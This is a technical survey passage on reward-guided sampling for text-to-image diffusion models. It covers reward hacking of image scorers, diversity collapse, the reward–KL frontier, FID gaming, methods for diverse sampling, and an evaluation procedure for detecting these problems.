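Kirstain and colleagues used several scorers, including the common aesthetic predictor, to each select one picture from 100 per prompt. Annotators preferred the picture selected with PickScore to the one selected with the aesthetic predictor 85% of the time, to a random picture from the same pool 82% of the time, and to an ordinary picture made from the plain prompt 71% of the time. Selecting by aesthetic score therefore seems to have gained nothing that the annotators valued over random selection, even though it must have raised that score.

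A held-out scorer costs less than annotators but can share the steering scorer's errors. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of pictures in which one had visible faults, such as duplicated limbs. Eight existing scorers rated the other picture higher only 39% to 68% of the time, counting ties as half. ImageReward did best, while HPS reached 53% and the aesthetic predictor 42%. When the researchers trained a generator on HPS, its aesthetic score also rose, but its scores for objects and composition fell. An evaluator who held out only the aesthetic predictor would have missed the problem. A fall in a held-out score is therefore more informative than a rise, though it can also reflect a conflict between two legitimate goals.

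**The exact tilt.** Comparing the steered set with the reweighted batch of base-model pictures described earlier can show whether the sampler lost variety that the target would have kept. If the scores for one prompt are roughly normal with standard deviation s, then N weighted pictures are worth about

N · exp(−λ²s²)

independent ones. A thousand base pictures are worth 368 when λs = 1, 18 when λs = 2 and less than one when λs = 3. The method therefore works only for fairly weak steering. It also can't clear the scorer, because the exact tilt toward a faulty scorer favours the faults too.

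Jena and colleagues propose a spectral distance that ignores shifts and rotations. They sort the eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices and sum the squared differences between corresponding eigenvalues. In the earlier Gaussian example, a set that moved without narrowing would score zero, while the exact tilt at λ = 1 would score 0.44. The measure distinguishes lost spread from a change of style, but still counts intended narrowing as a loss.

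If recall falls while precision against the base model holds steady, the pictures have probably become less varied while staying within the base model's range. If precision falls too, some pictures are outside that range, where the scorer is least reliable, so hacking is more likely. This check would miss the two-handled cups because the base model also makes them. Precision against photographs could reveal them if the features respond to handles.

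Higher precision isn't always better, either. Yang and colleagues compared real validation photographs with the training photographs and measured a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66. A one-step generator called pMF-H had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.59, so its pictures were more typical than real ones. Fine-tuning it to match feature statistics lowered precision to 0.77 and raised recall to 0.68, and people preferred the new version.

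Hacking should appear as a steering score that keeps rising after human ratings or held-out scores have peaked. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) shows this in training, where the HPSv2 score kept rising after the images had collapsed into heavy over-saturation at around step 160. Recall may start falling much earlier, since selecting from even two candidates narrows the set of outputs. If recall falls from n = 2 but held-out scores improve until n = 64, the early fall in recall is not a sign of hacking.

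No published study seems to follow human ratings and variety together as the search budget grows. Guimarães and Perona believe theirs is the first human evaluation of these search methods, but it covers one budget, and they report only the reward for their tests at up to 16 times the normal compute. *Flash-BoN* found a correlation of 0.75 between performance gains and the diversity of the candidates, but it used automated benchmarks, and users see only the winning picture, not the other candidates. Jena and colleagues asked 36 people about diversity, quality and prompt match, but they studied fine-tuned models rather than search. So nobody knows at what budget people start to dislike the pictures, or whether that happens before or after the loss of variety becomes noticeable.

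### When the indicator becomes the target

Adding FID to the reward, or tuning the steering strength until FID looks good, weakens FID as a test. *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) froze an ImageNet generator and learned one fixed perturbation for all its pictures, solely to lower FID. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56 even though the perturbation added visible noise. If the perturbation is just added to the pixels, the differences between pictures stay the same, so the lower FID reflects neither better pictures nor more variety.

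Training can exploit FID in the same way. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned several generators to minimise it and checked them with six feature networks. For each network, they divided the generator's distance from the training photographs by the distance for real validation photographs, so a ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training photographs as real ones are. One model, JiT-B, improved its FID from 3.71 to 0.76 while its average ratio worsened from 15.65 to 22.48. In a similar run by Gao and colleagues, the Inception distance improved by 29.4% over 25,000 training steps, while the CLIP distance, which was not part of the objective, worsened by 8.5%.

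Optimising a measure doesn't always make it useless. When Yang and colleagues optimised another model on measures from three networks together, the ratio for CLIP, which they had left out, fell from 23.3 to 9.8. With Inception alone, it fell only to 21.1. The improvement is credible because it appears in a measure not used in training. Steering should also be judged by a measure that wasn't used to tune it. If recall is used even to pick the best of ten λ values, it should no longer be used to judge the result.

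### A procedure for evaluators

The sample sizes below are rough minimums for a text-to-image model with fixed weights.

1. **Fix the comparison in advance.** Choose the steering scorer, the held-out measures and a series of budgets, such as n = 1, 4, 16 and 64. Keep the prompts and the classifier-free guidance setting the same throughout.

2. **Build the reference from the base model.** Jena and colleagues used 40 prompts with 50 seeds each, and gave the steered and unsteered models the same seeds. Make a second batch of 2,000 base pictures with new seeds to see how much each measure varies by chance. Add photographs with matching captions if they exist.

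3. **Log every picture.** Record the prompt, seed, NFE, running time, steering score, held-out scores, and Inception and DINO features. Include an object checker among the held-out measures, because the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 all build on CLIP. Also record the disagreement measure of He and colleagues, which is the share of the batch that a picture beats on the steering score minus its average share on the held-out scores. Inspect the 10% of pictures with the highest values.

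4. **Draw the score curves.** For best-of-n, a single pool of M candidates per prompt is enough. The candidate ranked i-th from the bottom wins a random draw of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging any held-out score with these weights gives its expected value at that n. The pool should be several times larger than the largest n, or a few pictures will decide the result. Other methods need a separate run at each budget.

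5. **Measure variety on fresh runs.** Generate 50 steered pictures per prompt at each budget, since winners from a single pool would repeat. Report DINO distances within prompts, then precision and recall against the first base batch. Pooled FID needs about 50,000 pictures, which at best-of-64 would mean generating 3.2 million, so most studies should leave it out.

6. **Compute the exact tilt if steering is weak enough.** When λs is below about 2, compare the steered set with weighted base pictures. For stronger steering, report that the cause of any narrowing is uncertain.

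7. **Ask people.** Test the unsteered model, the budget where held-out scores peak, and the largest budget. With about 550 pictures per condition, a difference of 8 percentage points is detectable. Ask about quality and prompt match for single pictures. For variety, show sets of eight and have people count the variants of a named attribute, such as the shape of the cup.

8. **Read the results together.** The table assumes that the steering score rose.

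| Human ratings | Variety and range | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Recall lower, about the same as the exact tilt | Intended narrowing |
| Higher | Recall lower than the exact tilt | The sampler lost variety |
| Lower | Recall unchanged | Hacking with variety kept |
| Lower | Recall lower | Hacking, plus narrowing that may have another cause |
| Unclear | Precision against the base model lower | Drift; collect more ratings of the pictures outside the base region |

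## What a gain in reward costs in fidelity and variety

A method that raises the average reward has to move its outputs away from the base model, and each gain requires a minimum KL divergence. The reward-tilted distribution has exactly that minimum, so we can use it to judge how much of a sampler's drift was needed for its gain in reward.

### The reward–KL frontier

Let p_λ be the tilted distribution at strength λ, and let q be any other distribution with the same average reward. Taking the logarithm of the formula for p_λ and averaging over q gives

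KL(q ‖ p_base) = KL(q ‖ p_λ) + KL(p_λ ‖ p_base)

The first term on the right is never negative, so q can't be closer to the base model than p_λ is. Plotting each tilt's average reward against its KL divergence gives a curve called the reward–KL frontier, and no sampler can get above it.

The slope of the curve follows from the constant Z. The derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the average reward, and its second derivative is the variance of the reward. So as λ rises,

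average reward grows at the rate Var(r)

KL grows at the rate λ · Var(r)

Dividing one by the other shows that an extra nat adds 1/λ units of reward, so each nat always adds less as steering gets stronger. Each extra unit of λ usually adds less reward too, because tilting tends to make the scores more alike. In the earlier Gaussian example, with base mean 0, base variance 1 and reward −(x − 1)², the variance of the reward is 6 at λ = 0, 0.37 at λ = 1 and 0.02 at λ = 5. The exception is when excellent pictures are rare. If 1% of pictures score 2 and the rest score 0, the average reward rises fastest near λ = 2.3, where the good pictures make up half of the samples.

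If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, a gain of g costs at least g²/(2s²) nats. Twice the gain costs four times the KL. This makes it easy to compare best-of-n with the frontier, since its KL has a known formula:

| n | Average gain, in standard deviations | KL of best-of-n | Least KL for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.56 |
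| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 2.75 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 4.55 | 4.00 |

Best-of-n drifts 14% to 20% further from the base model here than the minimum needed for the same reward, and the gap shrinks as n grows. This is consistent with the earlier result that best-of-n and the optimal tilt become equivalent for long outputs in language models. Best-of-n is very close to the frontier for a method that needs no gradients or tuning.

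Later gains in reward require more drift from the base model than earlier gains of the same size. Ma and colleagues raised the aesthetic score of FLUX.1-dev by 0.59 points with 96 candidates per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 3.6 nats from the base model. If the scores for each prompt are roughly normal, six candidates should give about half that gain with a divergence of just under 1 nat.

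### What sampler error adds

Comparing one-ending gradient guidance with an exact tilt at the same reward shows how much of the guidance's drift is wasted. By the formulas of Dandapanthula and Boffi, the guidance reached an average reward of −0.14 in the Gaussian example with λ = 1, with a drift of 1.15 nats, far more than the exact tilt's 0.44 nats. But an exact tilt with λ of about 3.5 also reaches −0.14, with a drift of 0.98 nats. Most of the extra drift therefore came from steering harder than λ = 1 implies, and only 0.16 nats brought no gain in reward.

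Stronger guidance quickly increases the unnecessary divergence from the base model. At λ = 5, the same guidance has an average reward of −0.026 and is 5.2 nats from the base model, while an exact tilt reaches that reward at 1.8 nats. Fresh noise during sampling reduces this excess to only about 0.02 nats in the stochastic version at λ = 1.

Reward damping, tempering and systematic resampling can bring a sampler closer to the target distribution, but they can't improve on the best possible trade-off between reward and fidelity and variety. MIRA's penalty reduces the loss of fidelity and variety mostly by limiting the gain in reward.

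### Why KL doesn't settle what users lose

In the comparison at −0.14, the exact tilt has a mean of 0.87 and a variance of 0.125, while guidance has a mean of 1.08 and a variance of 0.135. The exact tilt has a lower KL divergence from the base model because its mean is closer to the base model's, but it is also slightly less varied. A user who cared only about variety would prefer guidance.

KL also doesn't measure what the pictures look like, as the example of ranking pictures by a checksum showed. It describes one picture at a time, so it doesn't show when a batch contains four copies of an ordinary cup. The frontier is a good test of a sampler, but how much users lose depends on what they do with the pictures.

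### One picture or many

Diversity collapse matters little to someone who wants a single picture for a birthday card. They will use only one picture, so it is reasonable to trade all the variety for a better result. Drift still matters, because a high-scoring picture outside the base model's range may be broken. Best-of-n suits this case well. The main drawback of collapse is that if the user dislikes the picture and tries again, the sampler will return much the same one.

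Variety matters when a prompt returns a set of pictures. Parmar, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation* that many image platforms show four to eight pictures per prompt so that users can choose. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of coffee cup, and a user wants one of them but doesn't say which. Four near-copies will include that kind 25% of the time, four independently sampled pictures 68% of the time, and one picture of each kind every time.

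Better quality can't easily make up for that. In tests by Guimarães and Perona, people judged that 43% of unsteered Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures matched their prompts. If that rate held for every kind of cup, four independent pictures would include a correct picture of the right kind 37% of the time. The collapsed set would include one only 25% of the time, even if all its copies were flawless.

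The argument against collapse is even stronger for a dataset. A classifier learns little more from ten thousand pictures of one cup than from a few, and a fault that raises the score can end up in a large share of the examples. Collapse across many users is the hardest to notice, because each user may get one good picture. For prompts that named only an occupation, noise optimisation turned most non-White people in the pictures into White people, but no single picture revealed the pattern. Giving each user a more varied set may not help if every user gets the same four cups.

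Several methods try to improve the trade-off between reward and variety. Annealed Importance Guidance and DeRaDiff combine a base model with a tuned one, and DAV changes the model's weights. The experiments on group inference, particle guidance and optimising noise for variety used fixed models.

### Adjusting the strength of a tuned model

A steering method can use a different λ for every picture, but fine-tuning normally fixes the strength in advance. Jena and colleagues needed 32 GPU hours for each strength they tried, so testing their eight KL penalties took 256 hours for each combination of model and scorer. Their Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG) keeps both models and mixes their predictions while sampling:

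mixed prediction = γₜ · base prediction + (1 − γₜ) · tuned prediction

The base model's weight γₜ is 1 at pure noise and falls to 0 at the finished picture. The early steps settle which kind of picture will appear, and the later ones fill in detail. The base model can therefore determine whether the picture shows a mug or a glass, and the tuned model can then make it more attractive. Tempering applies the same idea to particle methods by keeping early rewards weak.

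Jena and colleagues tested AIG on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL after fine-tuning each on PickScore or HPSv2. They compared it with KL penalties during training and with shrinking the tuned model's weight changes. AIG gave the best trade-off between reward and variety, though its lead was smaller for the models trained on HPSv2. In more than 1,500 votes, people also found its pictures more varied and better than those of the tuned model alone. The vote didn't include the other two methods, so it doesn't show whether people prefer AIG to a well-chosen KL penalty.

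AIG achieves somewhat lower reward than the tuned model alone, and it runs both networks at every step where γₜ is between 0 and 1. It also assumes that every kind of picture the base model makes has a high-reward version nearby. That often holds for style, but if the base model has already laid out three cups, the tuned model can't easily produce the two in the prompt. Consistent with this, Jena and colleagues found little improvement in prompt match.

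Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, also mix two models, but with a constant weight w. Their method relies on an exact property of tilted distributions. If the tuned model follows the tilt at strength λ, then

p_base^(1 − w) · p_tuned^w ∝ p_base · exp(wλ · r)

so a mixture with w = 0.5 is the tilt at half the strength. DeRaDiff can't compute this mixture for finished pictures, so it mixes the Gaussian distributions of each denoising step. If both have the same variance, the new mean is just the weighted average of the two means.

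Mixing step by step only approximates the intended tilt. In the Gaussian example, mixing a tuned model that follows the tilt at λ = 2 with the base model at w = 0.5 should give the tilt at λ = 1, with mean 0.67 and variance 0.33. With a stochastic sampler and many small steps, the mixture instead has mean 0.55 and variance 0.40, which is about what λ = 0.68 would give. In this case DeRaDiff gets the strength wrong but still lands almost exactly on the frontier, wasting only about 0.001 nats. That is fine for a user who judges the setting by its results.

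Manujith and colleagues tuned SDXL at six KL penalties from 500 to 10,000, and used DeRaDiff to imitate the more strongly penalised models from the less penalised ones. The mean error in PickScore was 0.00036, or 0.15% of the average score. But that is more than half the range of the imitated models' scores, which ran only from 0.2308 to 0.2314, so the averages can't show that DeRaDiff tracks small changes in penalty strength. The sample pictures are more persuasive. Starting from a visibly over-optimised model with a penalty of 500, DeRaDiff recovered much of the detail and style of a model trained with a penalty of 2,000.

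DeRaDiff works less well when w is above 1, which means approximating stronger tuning than the model received. Using a model trained with a penalty of 2,000 to imitate one trained with a penalty of 500 gave a PickScore of 0.2243 instead of 0.2273. DeRaDiff runs two networks at each step, but it saves about 336 GPU hours for each tuning strength that no longer needs its own training run. Manujith and colleagues compared average PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP scores, none of which measures variety.

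### Choosing pictures as a set

The frontier limits the distribution of each picture, but not how the pictures in a batch relate to one another. Suppose four pictures each follow the exact tilt at λ = 1 in the Gaussian example. If they are independent, the average squared difference between two of them is 0.67. If every pair has a correlation of −1/3, the lowest possible for four pictures, the average squared difference rises by a third to 0.89, while the average reward and each picture's KL divergence stay the same.

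Parmar and colleagues get a similar benefit by selection. Their method, group inference, starts M candidates and keeps the K that maximise

sum of quality scores + w · sum of distances between all pairs

CLIPScore measured quality, and DINO distance measured difference. Suppose two images of backlit cups score 1.00 and 0.98 and are 0.1 apart, while an image of an espresso glass scores 0.90 and is 0.8 from each of them. If a pair's total is the sum of its quality scores plus w times the distance between them, with w = 0.5, the two cups total 2.03, and the better cup and the glass total 2.30. The program picks the more varied pair, whose average quality is 0.04 lower.

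To save compute, the program scores predictions of the finished pictures and drops candidates while they are still noisy. With 64 candidates and 20 steps, it might run 64, 32, 16 and 8 candidates in the first four steps, then four for the remaining 16. That takes 184 evaluations, compared with 1,280 for finishing all 64 candidates and 80 for making four ordinary pictures. Early predictions can be unreliable. On multi-step models, their scores had a correlation above 0.7 with the final scores after five steps, but the program in this example stops dropping candidates after four. The losses seem modest in practice, since early dropping reached similar combined scores in up to 73% less time.

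Parmar and colleagues asked people which of two sets of pictures was more varied and which of two pictures was better. The table shows how often people chose group inference. Interval guidance applies classifier-free guidance during only part of the sampling run.

| Model | Compared with | More varied | Better quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Weak classifier-free guidance | 88% | 86% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Interval guidance | 53% | 58% |
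| FLUX.1-dev | Particle guidance | 81% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Weak classifier-free guidance | 77% | 81% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Interval guidance | 58% | 58% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Particle guidance | 79% | 86% |

The narrow lead over interval guidance matters for anyone short of compute, because that method needs no extra candidates.

Group inference also limits drift. The four pictures come from 64 unmodified runs, so no kind of picture can become more than 16 times as common as under the base model. Picking the best of 16 runs, and doing this four times, has the same limit. But selection can't supply variety that the base model lacks. For "A photo of a Ferrari", FLUX.1-schnell made only red cars, so group inference could vary the pose but not the colour.

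**Particle guidance** changes the pictures instead of choosing among them. Corso, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Particle Guidance*, denoise a batch together and add a push that makes each picture less similar to the others:

push on picture i = −α · gradient of Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here k measures similarity and α sets the strength. The batch doesn't need extra candidates, and a simple k adds little computation. Corso and colleagues report more variety on Stable Diffusion at about the same quality. Parmar and colleagues used DINO features for k and saw a sharp loss of quality, and the gradients took a lot of memory. The two groups tested different base models, so both findings may be right.

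*Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (Vinograd, Achituve and Fetaya, 2026) explains why repulsion can damage pictures. Repulsion pushes every picture away from its neighbours, even when the batch is already varied enough, and this changes the distribution that each picture follows. The paper's method, EDDY, also moves individual pictures, but as many enter each region as leave it, so the distribution stays the same.

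They prove that if the pictures start independent, stirring leaves them independent, so the batch gains no variety. EDDY therefore starts with linked noises. It draws n noises, subtracts their average and multiplies the results by √(n/(n − 1)). Each noise is still exactly Gaussian, but for n = 4 every pair has a correlation of −1/3, as in the example above. Once the pictures are linked, the push can also change their individual distributions, though this change disappears if the links do.

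Vinograd and colleagues report that EDDY gives better quality and prompt match than particle guidance at the same level of variety on FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-klein and SDXL. With DINO features, it adds 10% to 15% to the running time on FLUX. They also found that a substantial part of EDDY's variety comes from taking large denoising steps, which counts as an error in the theory. The proof therefore explains why EDDY should do less damage than repulsion, but it doesn't explain most of what EDDY does in practice. EDDY is also considerably harder to implement than picking four pictures from 64.

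### Noise optimised for variety

Harrington and colleagues' method can produce variety that ordinary seeds rarely give. It uses gradients to change four starting noises together, with an objective that rewards both the quality of each picture and the differences among the four. If a picture's quality falls below a threshold, the program can return its noise to the last acceptable version.

The table compares this with group inference from 64 candidates. HPSv2 measures quality, and DreamSim distance, which is not part of the objective, measures variety. "Pink" noise has stronger broad patterns and weaker fine ones than ordinary noise. Harrington and colleagues tried it because their optimisation mostly changed the broad patterns.

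| Model | Method | DreamSim | Vendi, out of 4 | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | Independent seeds | 0.262 | 2.00 | 0.284 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Group inference | 0.336 | 2.77 | 0.273 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Optimised noise | 0.457 | 4.00 | 0.292 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Independent seeds | 0.307 | 2.01 | 0.304 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Group inference | 0.413 | 2.47 | 0.296 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Optimised noise | 0.446 | 2.75 | 0.293 |
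| FLUX.1-schnell | Pink noise alone | 0.362 | 2.21 | 0.297 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Optimised pink noise | 0.495 | 3.04 | 0.279 |

The perfect Vendi score on SDXL-Turbo is weak evidence of greater variety, because the optimisation maximised a closely related score on the same DINO features. The rise in DreamSim distance is better evidence. HPSv2 was also part of the objective on SDXL-Turbo, so its small rise there doesn't show that quality improved. On FLUX.1-schnell, HPSv2 fell by 4%, or by 8% with pink noise. Quality fell less in a test with prompts averaging 67 words, where DreamSim distance rose from 0.197 to 0.285 and PickScore, which was not in the objective, fell from 0.217 to 0.215.

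Pink noise alone sacrifices the least of any change in the table, raising DreamSim distance by 18% while lowering HPSv2 by 2% and adding almost no compute. But pink noise has a spatial pattern that the network did not see in training. A length penalty would not detect this pattern, because the program rescales the noise to its usual variance.

Optimisation can be fast if the aim is modest. With pink noise, it took about 2 seconds to produce more varied pictures than ordinary group inference on SDXL-Turbo, while group inference took about 11. The runs in the table are much longer, with up to 150 rounds on SDXL-Turbo (about 52 seconds for four pictures) and 80 on FLUX.1-schnell (about 87 seconds). The method also needs gradients through the whole sampler, and Harrington and colleagues found FLUX.1-schnell sensitive to the settings. All the models they optimised generate in a few steps, so a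 50-step model would need much more computation.

### Searching first and distilling afterwards

DAV, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, moves the cost of searching from each new picture into training. It alternates between two stages:

1. The program searches for high-reward pictures with the current model. At each denoising step it proposes several next states, using reward gradients if they exist, and chooses among them by weight.
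2. It then trains the model to make the paths it found more likely.

The second stage minimises KL(search results ‖ model), which becomes large if the model leaves out any kind of picture that the search found. The usual reinforcement learning objective reverses the order, so a model can score well while covering only one kind. DAV-KL is a version that also penalises divergence from the original model. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 animal prompts, with LPIPS distance computed over all pairs, as in the earlier comparison with DAS.

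| Method | Weights | Aesthetic score | LPIPS distance | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Fixed | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DAS | Fixed | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV | Tuned | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | Tuned | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAV-KL with search | Tuned | 8.66 | 0.58 | 1.14 |

DAV kept more variety than the other fine-tuning methods, whose LPIPS distances were between 0.39 and 0.48. But DAS, which steers the fixed model, beat DAV-KL on both aesthetic score and variety, with a slightly lower ImageReward. DAV-KL's main advantage over DAS is speed, because after training it generates images without any search. Searching again with the tuned model raised the aesthetic score by another 1.67 points without reducing LPIPS distance further, but it removed the speed advantage.

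Training with DAV takes a lot of computation, and Lee and colleagues name the repeated search as its main limitation. A simpler version that searched only with the original model failed to raise the aesthetic score, so a single round of searching and copying doesn't seem to be enough. Because DAV ties the model to one reward, it makes sense for someone who will generate many pictures with the same scorer. A loss of variety also affects the most pictures in that case.
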